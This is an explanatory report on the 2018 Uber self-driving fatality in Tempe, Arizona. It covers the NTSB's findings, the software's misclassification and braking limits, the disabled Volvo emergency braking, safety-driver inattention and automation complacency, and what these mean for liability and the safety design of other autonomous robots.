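# The 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Arizona: lessons for public trust and liability in other autonomous robots

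## The crash in Tempe and the terms needed to follow it

On the night of Sunday, 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. People had already died in partly automated cars, including a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016 who was using the company's Autopilot system (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). But Autopilot only assists a driver, who remains in charge. Uber's test car was supposed to do all the driving itself, and Herzberg had no part in the test.

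Lawyers, engineers and regulators have argued over the case ever since, partly because the software, the employee in the driving seat, the company that put them both on the road, and the state that let it do so all contributed to the crash. Similar questions now come up for other autonomous robots, meaning machines that sense their surroundings, decide and move without step-by-step human control. In the summer of 2026, *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026) reported a lawsuit from the same city, in which a university worker alleges that a food-delivery robot backed into her on campus and left her with severe and permanent injuries.

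### The night of 18 March

The car came from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which Uber set up in 2015 to develop automated vehicles. ATG was based in Pittsburgh and had more than 1,000 staff. In Tempe it kept 40 test cars and employed 254 people to ride in them. Each car was a Volvo XC90 SUV in which ATG had installed its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake without a human. The system was still in development, so ATG relied on a safety driver, a person who must watch the road and take over when the system fails. That night the safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez, 44, who had done the job since June 2017.

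The fullest account of what happened is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. (Its investigators use the term "vehicle operator" for the safety driver.)

Vasquez's car was on a fixed 11.2-mile (18 km) test loop that included downtown Tempe. The ADS would engage only on routes that ATG had mapped. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the computer in control. A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took the wheel and switched the system back on about ten seconds later. The computer then drove until the collision, a period that most accounts give as "19 minutes".

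Just before 10 p.m. the car was on its second lap, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), which was the speed limit. The road was dry and street lamps lit it. To the left lay a landscaped median some 70 feet wide. Its brick paving, in the shape of a large X, looked like a footpath, although four signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north. Herzberg set out eastwards from the median with the bicycle at her left side. She crossed the space where two left-turn lanes begin, then the left through lane, and then walked into the lane the car was using. (The city has since torn out the bricks and put down rocks that are hard to walk on.)

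The ADS did not brake for Herzberg. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her personal phone. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it. The car struck Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. at 39 mph (63 km/h). Herzberg died at the scene, and Vasquez was unhurt.

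### From sensing to braking

A self-driving car works as a chain of five steps, each of which takes its input from the step before. In ATG's system they went roughly like this:

1. Sense. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances by timing the return of laser pulses, out to more than 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras recorded images.
2. Classify. Software combined these readings into objects and gave each one a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything it could not identify.
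3. Predict. From the label and the object's past positions, the software projected where the object would go next. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of carrying on along that lane.
4. Plan. The mapped route served as the starting plan. If an object's projected path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.
5. Act. The computer sent commands to the steering, the throttle and the brakes.

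An early mistake therefore affects the later steps. Suppose the software labels a person crossing the road as a car driving along it. It then predicts a path parallel to the test car's, so the planning step finds no conflict and sends no braking command, even though the brakes work.

Delivery robots, drones, warehouse vehicles and humanoid robots use much the same chain, but the harm caused by a failure in it varies. An SUV of about 2.3 tonnes at 39 mph has roughly 350,000 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed). A 50 kg delivery robot at a brisk walking pace, 1.8 metres per second, has about 80. The slow robot can also stop almost on the spot whenever its software produces an uncertain result. ATG's Volvo needed about two seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph, and a needless emergency stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous. A drone lacks the delivery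 robot's easy fallback because it has to stay in the air or land somewhere.

Surroundings matter too. Many industrial machines work behind fences or among trained staff, while a delivery robot shares the pavement with children, dogs and wheelchair users who never agreed to be near it. Supervision may be the largest difference. Uber had a person in every car who could brake, whereas a delivery robot has nobody on board, and its remote supervisor, a person who watches or assists from a distance, may have several robots to look after.

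### Two common errors about the crash

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the ADS tracked her until the collision, though many people still believe that the car's sensors missed her in the dark. Darkness was a poor explanation because lidar supplies its own light, as the transport researcher Noah Goodall pointed out within days in IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018). He described three ways the lidar might have failed: it never detected her, it detected her but misclassified her, or it classified her correctly but the prediction of her movements was wrong. Data that Uber later handed over ruled out a failure to detect her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the trouble began with classification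 and prediction.

It is also wrong to assume that the dash-camera video shows what a driver would have seen. In that footage the road is nearly black, and Herzberg appears about two seconds before the car reaches her. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, relied on the car's cameras when she said the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018).

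NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days found visibility considerably better than in the recording, and attributed part of the difference to the camera's resolution and lens. On 22 March, Tempe police stationed an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle at the edge of the roadway and drove the same SUV towards her at 5 mph. The officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet away. Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) made public a lighting study that a consultancy, Wolf Technical Services, had produced for the police that year. The study found that light levels were two to three times what a driver needs to make out colour and fine detail, and that Vasquez could have recognised a person walking across the road from 1,700 feet, with or without headlights. The consultants could find no reason why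 Uber's video was so underexposed. By then the police had dropped their chief's early view and described the crash as "entirely avoidable".

These distances slightly overstate the case against Vasquez. An officer who approaches at 5 mph, knowing that a colleague is standing in the road, can spot a pedestrian more easily than a driver at 45 mph who expects no one. The car was also coming out of a long curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The NTSB took this into account and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

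### What the NTSB found

Congress gives the NTSB the job of working out why accidents happen and recommending changes, but the board cannot impose them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the board does not write operating standards or certify companies, equipment or people. A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety standards. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The "probable cause" in its reports is a judgement about safety and does not bind courts.

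The board adopted its findings on Tempe on 19 November 2019. It gave as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It then named these contributing factors:

- ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- ATG's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers.
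- ATG's lack of adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, the decline in a person's monitoring of a machine that rarely fails.
- Herzberg's crossing of Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The board attributed all of ATG's failings on this list to an "inadequate safety culture". Its detailed findings are more cautious than the list about the role of drugs. A blood test found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and the board wrote that Herzberg's unsafe crossing was "possibly" due to the drug.

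Phoenix New Times read the report as blaming the crash squarely on Vasquez, and the probable cause alone does read that way. Neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors include the software's errors, because the board expected an experimental system to make errors. It reasoned that the danger of those errors depends on the safeguards around the system, so it addressed the misclassification of Herzberg as something ATG had failed to plan for. The Volvo already had one such safeguard, its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), a production-car function that brakes by itself when a collision is near. ATG's design switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. The board found that doing this without fully replacing the function had increased the risk of testing on public roads. In an added statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the event an accident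 and described it as a crash that was "predictable and avoidable".

### Three kinds of legal responsibility

Negligence is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care. RVCC's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a college textbook, lists its elements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. More than one person can be negligent in the same event. Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to traffic when crossing outside a crosswalk, and it required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, wherever that pedestrian was.

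Product liability is a producer's legal responsibility for harm that a defective product causes. The alleged defect is usually in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, and in many American states an injured person can win without proving that the producer was careless.

Criminal negligence is much more serious than ordinary negligence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, it means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Someone who perceives the risk and disregards it is reckless, which is worse. A person who causes a death with criminal negligence commits negligent homicide, according to the state statute that Counsel Stack publishes as *Negligent homicide; classification*. Vasquez faced this charge.

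### Main dates after the crash

- 19 March 2018: Uber stops testing self-driving cars on public roads everywhere.
- 26 March 2018: Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, orders the suspension of Uber's testing in the state.
- 20 December 2018: Uber resumes road tests in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.
- March 2019: An Arizona county attorney finds "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Fortune (2019) reported.
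- 19 November 2019: The NTSB adopts its report.
- 15 September 2020: Vasquez faces a charge of negligent homicide after a grand jury indictment; the date is from *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.
- December 2020: Uber agrees to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.
- 28 July 2023: Vasquez pleads guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentences her to three years of supervised probation.

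## Why the software did not brake for a person it had detected

ATG's software tracked Elaine Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, and for the first four it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. When that prediction proved wrong, ATG's emergency rules prevented braking until the car had almost reached her. The NTSB could reconstruct this sequence in detail because ATG gave investigators the ADS's recorded data and replayed the sensor output for them. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the fault lay in the design.

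### The last 5.6 seconds

The log has a new line wherever the label or the predicted path changed. The left through lane is immediately to the left of the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still |
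| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
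| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected Herzberg first and gave the software an estimate of her speed. When lidar then detected her, the software used the lidar reading instead, because it ranked its sensors and gave more weight to recent observations. It treated her as a new object with no tracking history and no measurable speed, and discarded the radar's estimate.

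After that, the log shows that each time the label changed, the software reset its prediction to an object standing still. If the label lasted for another reading, the software predicted travel along the left through lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg was actually walking across the road from left to right, and at 3.9 seconds she had just stepped into the left through lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. That plan would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the gap had closed and the software registered an emergency.

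By then the car was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction on its route, not for her. The software had planned this gradual slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

### Why every prediction was wrong

ATG's software discarded an object's tracking history, the list of its past positions, each time the object's label changed. Those positions show whether an object is moving sideways. Between the first radar reading and 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had crossed roughly three metres of road at a right angle to the traffic, which a car in a traffic lane would not do. If the software had kept those positions, they would have provided good evidence against the label "vehicle", or at least a basis for predicting a path that continued to the right.

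The relabelling was a fault that ATG could have tested for. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that developers need written, checkable rules for what perception software must do. One example rule is that the software must classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The usual scores for image classifiers judge one frame at a time, so an object can flicker between labels without the flicker counting as an error. A program can check the stability rule automatically on recorded data, without anyone marking the right answers first. The software's track of Herzberg broke the rule repeatedly. But meeting the rule would not have been enough, because software that called her a vehicle throughout would have met it and still predicted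 that she would drive up the left lane.

Objects labelled "other" had a different problem. The software gave them no goal, such as carrying on along their lane, so it assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone but not for an unidentified object moving towards the car's lane, and the software could not tell the two apart while it kept discarding the evidence of movement.

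Labeling Herzberg a pedestrian would not have guaranteed that the car braked, either. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it assigned them no goal, although it could extrapolate a path from a person's observed speed if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough. A correct label might therefore have saved her, but probably only if the software had kept it steadily.

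ATG knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and several drivers, including Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along 500 feet of this part of Mill Avenue on one day in June 2018. A nearby concert had probably raised the numbers, but people were walking there even though the stretch has no pavement.

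The log also shows that these faults depended on one another. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use a little of the tracking history. It still predicted travel along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. Keeping the history would have helped only if the software had also let the observed movement outweigh the assumed goal.

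### How ATG limited emergency braking

Two months after the crash, NTSB's *Preliminary Report* passed on Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Many retellings still put it that way. The fuller account, in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, describes a set of rules that allowed hard braking in principle:

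1. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The rate of build-up is called jerk. At 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².
2. It then withheld braking for one second, which is the step known as action suppression. During that second it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over, but got no alert.
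3. If the hazard was still there after the second and the car could avoid it within both limits, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If the limits were too tight to avoid the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften the blow.

Together, these rules meant that the software would never brake hard for a real obstacle that stayed where it was. A car that holds its speed towards a fixed obstacle needs harder braking with every metre, so a collision that was beyond the limits at the start of the one-second delay was further beyond them at the end. Step 3 could therefore apply only when the hazard had eased in the meantime, for instance because the other road user had moved. Otherwise, avoiding a collision depended on the safety driver. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

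ATG said it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that was not there. The fear had a basis. A former test driver told Business Insider that repeated hard braking had once left him too sick to stand. A manager then rode in the car and took drivers off that route until engineers fixed the problem. Needless braking also risked rear-end collisions. In the 18 months before the crash, ATG logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. It is not clear how many of those followed a needless stop.

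Employees also told Business Insider that the decision to turn off emergency braking came partly from a wish to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for about April 2018. The NTSB reports no such motive. The two explanations are compatible, since braking hard for no reason is dangerous and would also make a bad impression on a passenger.

The log contradicts a related story from May 2018. According to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw*, the news site The Information had reported that Uber's software was tuned to react less to objects such as plastic bags, and that the tuning went too far. That suggests a filter that treated Herzberg as a harmless object. In 4brad's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, explains that ATG had a general ban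 on braking beyond a threshold, which applied to everything, rather than a special rule that dismissed her as a false alarm.

The NTSB accepts in its report that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system that is bound to make mistakes. It objects to combining that pause with a design that did not brake for a crash the car could no longer avoid.

### What the brakes could still have done

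The calculations below, which are not the NTSB's, estimate the effect of these rules by applying textbook formulas to the agency's logged speeds. They start 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency.

The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, 1.2 seconds before impact. Averaging the logged speeds gives 18.7 metres for the next second and 3.6 metres for the last fifth of a second, so Herzberg was about 22.3 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of v²/2d, or 19.3² ÷ 44.6, which is about 8.4 m/s². The car averaged up to 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², in police tests at the site, but ATG's limit was 7 m/s².

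| Braking from 1.2 seconds out | Speed on reaching Herzberg | Energy compared with the real impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at once | Car stops after 20.7 m, about 1.6 m short | None |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17.5 mph | About a fifth |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | About 23 mph | Just over a third |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit that night) | About 35 mph | About four-fifths |
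| None, apart from slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph | All of it |

Under constant braking, a car's speed v after distance d is given by v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the starting speed and a the deceleration. If jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, is limited to j, the car loses ½jt² of speed in t seconds and covers ut − jt³/6 metres. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car reaches Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, before its deceleration reaches the 7 m/s² limit. The jerk limit therefore restricted braking more than the limit on braking force did.

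These figures are too favourable to the car. They assume no delay between the command and the brakes, but at 19.3 metres per second the car covers 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second, more than the whole margin in the top row. They also start from no braking, although the car was already slowing a little for its turn, and they assume that Uber kept the 7 m/s² cap when it later raised the jerk limit. However, they treat Herzberg as standing still. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later than it did, and she might have walked another half metre or so by then.

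Even with those caveats, the one-second pause left the car too little distance to brake effectively. When the pause ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from her, and full braking from there would have slowed it only to about 36 mph before impact.

Under ATG's own gentle braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its cruising speed, and it was at least that far from Herzberg until about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted by 2.5 seconds before impact that she was crossing, it could have stopped for her with fairly comfortable braking, without an emergency or suppression.

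### The Volvo brakes that ATG had switched off

Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system took over. Volvo and Uber's Advanced Technologies Group gave the NTSB two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might have misread the other's signals, and Volvo had not built the brake module to choose between two sets of commands.

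These were real engineering problems, but they could be solved. By December 2018, ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority, and City Safety stayed on during automated driving.

Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle to make 20 versions of her crossing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, with no help from the driver. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

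Volvo's AEB activated only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software recognised the emergency, but unlike that software, it braked immediately and hard.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation favored its product in some respects. It assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also at the edge of City Safety's range, since the system handled pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 30 mph. A car braking from 43 mph would still be going at least 13 mph, which is hard to reconcile with a worst case of under 10 mph.

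Independent tests gave similar but less precise results. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. In Britain, Thatcham Research rebuilt the Tempe crash on a closed track, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The American insurers' safety institute reached a similar view, and its chief research officer, David Zuby, told reporters that the death might not have occurred if the system had been able to intervene, according to Claims Journal (2018). Herzberg would probably have survived if the car had been an ordinary XC90, though it is much less certain that it would have missed her.

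### Uber's fixes and the rerun

By the time ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed each of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's past positions even when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. ATG had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking even if it could only reduce the force of a crash.

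ATG then fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. In this rerun, the software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, from about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began controlled braking more than four seconds before that time, which prevented the crash.

The rerun is encouraging, but it is a weak test. Uber ran it on a case its engineers had studied for months, using software that contained other changes besides those listed here. It cannot show which fix mattered or how the software would have handled a more unusual scene. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed action suppression, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

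### Avoiding things without naming them

ATG's software had to classify an object correctly before it could usefully predict where it would go, whereas a person who sees an unfamiliar shape moving into the road brakes before working out what it is. Any robot that moves among people can have the same weakness, and the remedy is to let it avoid any object in its path, even one it cannot identify.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, count Tempe among four fatal crashes that motivated their work, and they state the problem of avoiding obstacles mathematically. A vehicle succeeds if it is in its destination D at some step and was outside every obstacle, O₁ to O_M, at all earlier steps. Being outside every obstacle is the same as being outside their union, O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M, so the planner can work from a single map of occupied space without distinguishing or classifying the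 obstacles.

The proof assumes that the planner knows which space will be occupied at each future step, and ATG's software got this wrong. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help with prediction, but for safety they replace them with a cruder test of whether the obstacle and the vehicle could end up in the same place within the time the vehicle needs to stop. The car in Tempe needed about two seconds to stop. Someone on foot can cover three metres or more in that time, so the test would have flagged Herzberg while she was still in the next lane, however the software had labelled her.

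The design puts this test in a separate safety layer, which uses a simple geometric method on lidar data and can override the main software. The method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. An engineer can use that guarantee and the strength of the brakes to calculate the highest speed at which the vehicle is sure to stop in time.

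A safety layer that can override the main software causes needless stops, which ATG was trying to avoid. In a follow-up paper, *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) concede that the earlier design could be far too cautious even when the main software was working properly, because its only response was a full stop. In the new version, the safety layer first reports which limit the main software's plan breaks and requests another plan. It overrides the main software only if the second plan also fails.

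The approach suits small machines particularly well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose safety controller does not use the cameras and reduces the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. These distances do not identify the obstacle, but a slow robot can reasonably stop for any obstacle, much as many industrial machines make protective stops when anything comes too close.

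Better recognition has not removed the need for such a layer. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a car's onboard model reached a recall (the share of objects it found) of 0.83 for familiar kinds of object and 0.71 for unfamiliar ones. It drew boxes around a litter bin and a vending machine but could not label them reliably. The paper also describes the trade-off ATG faced, in which catching more unknown objects means raising more false alarms about known ones. Other researchers have moved away from fixed categories. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) says such categories can miss things like construction debris and overhanging branches, and maps occupied and free space instead. *TriO* (2026) detects obstacles from their geometry alone.

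A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows that a rule for unidentified objects is not enough by itself. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), the software had lost track of her as a person, but Cruise had programmed it to treat unclassified "occupied space" as a possible pedestrian, which Koopman counts among the things that went right. Even so, the software did not command hard braking until about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

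The software then lost track of her again. It classified the collision as a side impact, and after stopping, the car pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her 20 feet, though her legs were in view of one of its cameras. Koopman recommends that such software keep assuming a person may be present after it loses track of them.

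## Why the safety driver did not intervene, and how Uber managed that risk

ATG designed its car to rely on a person to brake in any emergency that the software could not resolve with gentle maneuvers. On 18 March 2018 that person was Rafaela Vasquez, who did not brake until after the car had hit Elaine Herzberg because she was looking down. She may have chosen to ignore the road, but ATG may also have given her a job that few people do well for long and then rarely checked how she was doing it.

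### What Vasquez was looking at

NTSB investigators used video from a driver-facing camera that ATG had installed to work out where Vasquez looked during the car's 39 minutes on public roads. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, or 34 per cent of that time. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg about 23 minutes later. A car at the speed limit there covers some 530 metres in 26.5 seconds. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car displays recommend designing tasks so that each glance takes two seconds or less.

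In about the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds, so Vasquez missed nearly all of Herzberg's walk across the road. She looked up about a second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reported that Tempe police thought she looked up later, half a second before the collision.

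The camera did not show what she was looking at. In the video, she takes a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and puts it at the bottom of the console, below ATG's mounted tablet and out of the camera's view. Investigators later found a slot there that could hold a phone at a good viewing angle for the driver. Records that police obtained from the streaming companies show that her account was playing a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire trip.

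Vasquez has given a different account, and it has changed over time. KQED reported that soon after the crash she told the NTSB she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not been using her personal or work phone. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. The video contradicts her about the personal phone. The tablet's records show that she last touched it 19 minutes before the crash and that it required no input from her afterwards. She could still have looked at it without touching it, since it displayed the route and the car's movement, but she was looking at a point below it.

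Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing only as sound through the car's speakers, which they said Uber allowed. In ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, they say she was reading work-related chat messages on her work phone. That is hard to reconcile with her first interview, in which the work phone lay unused on the next seat. The streaming records do not disprove the lawyers' version, because they show only that the programme was playing, not that she was watching it. The NTSB's case against that version therefore rests on where she put the phone and where she was looking, which is good circumstantial evidence but not direct proof that she was watching a screen.

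The dispute matters because Uber would bear more of the blame if its messages distracted the driver than if a talent show did. On either account, she was looking away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

To reach the estimate that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, NTSB investigators relied on police braking tests, which implied that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. They combined that figure with two possible starting points:

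- The car came out of the long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, when Herzberg had just stepped into the left through lane. A driver looking along a straight road would have had her in view. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time.
- The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A driver who saw her then, while still in the curve, would have had 3.5 seconds.

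These figures are slightly too strict. The board in effect subtracted the whole stopping time from the time available, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at a steady speed. If we calculate from distances instead, and assume the car needed roughly 22 metres to stop, a driver had about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve, or 4.2 from the first radar detection, before the car had to start braking. Some of that extra time would go on moving a foot to the pedal and pressing it. American road designers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice something and react, so an ordinary attentive driver had a good chance of stopping, and a very good chance of at least slowing down a lot.

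Unlike an ordinary driver, however, a safety driver who sees a person in the road has to decide whether the car is about to brake on its own. ATG expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had made an error or misclassified something. Even within its gentle braking limits, the car could have waited until about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped for Herzberg. Until then, a watching driver could not have told from the lack of braking that anything was wrong. A driver who waited for proof that the software had failed would have had about one second left in which to brake hard.

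Experiments suggest that this kind of waiting is common. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Of 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminded them to supervise it. The participants were not trained test drivers, and most of them avoided the object. But the result means that the NTSB estimated the time a good driver would have had to respond, and some people with their eyes on the road would have done worse. The board's formal finding is consistent with this, since it says only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash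 or reduce its force.

### Why people stop watching a machine that works

Researchers have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it took a double step, and they had to press a key. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reported that they missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and that their performance did not recover after that.

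Mackworth's watchers had no automated system to rely on. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who did in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), which the NTSB cites in its report on Tempe. In four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, and the volunteers had to catch them.

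The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a further experiment, where monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

The volunteers could still spot a fault, but they had shifted their attention to their other work because the machine seemed to be handling the gauges. The researchers call this automation complacency. It differs from Mackworth's effect, in which attention declines even when a person has nothing else to do.

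Summarising earlier research, the NTSB wrote that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. As engineers remove faults from a self-driving car, the safety driver sees fewer of them, expects fewer, and is less ready for the next one, so worse supervision cancels part of the safety gained from better software. Each uneventful lap of the route gave Vasquez another reason to think she could look away.

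Crews and drivers have also relied too heavily on automation outside the laboratory. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its officers trusted an automated navigation system that had lost its satellite signal more than a day earlier. The NTSB also cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in its findings on two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018.

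A more recent study, published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, followed 14 ordinary drivers who each used a Tesla for about a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot in total, and the cars gave them 3,858 reminders to pay attention. The drivers learned to answer the early reminders quickly enough to stop them escalating, and they looked away and did other things more often just after a reminder had ended. With 14 drivers and one make of car, the study cannot give a reliable rate for drivers in general, but it shows people adapting to the supervision itself, which a single simulator session would not reveal.

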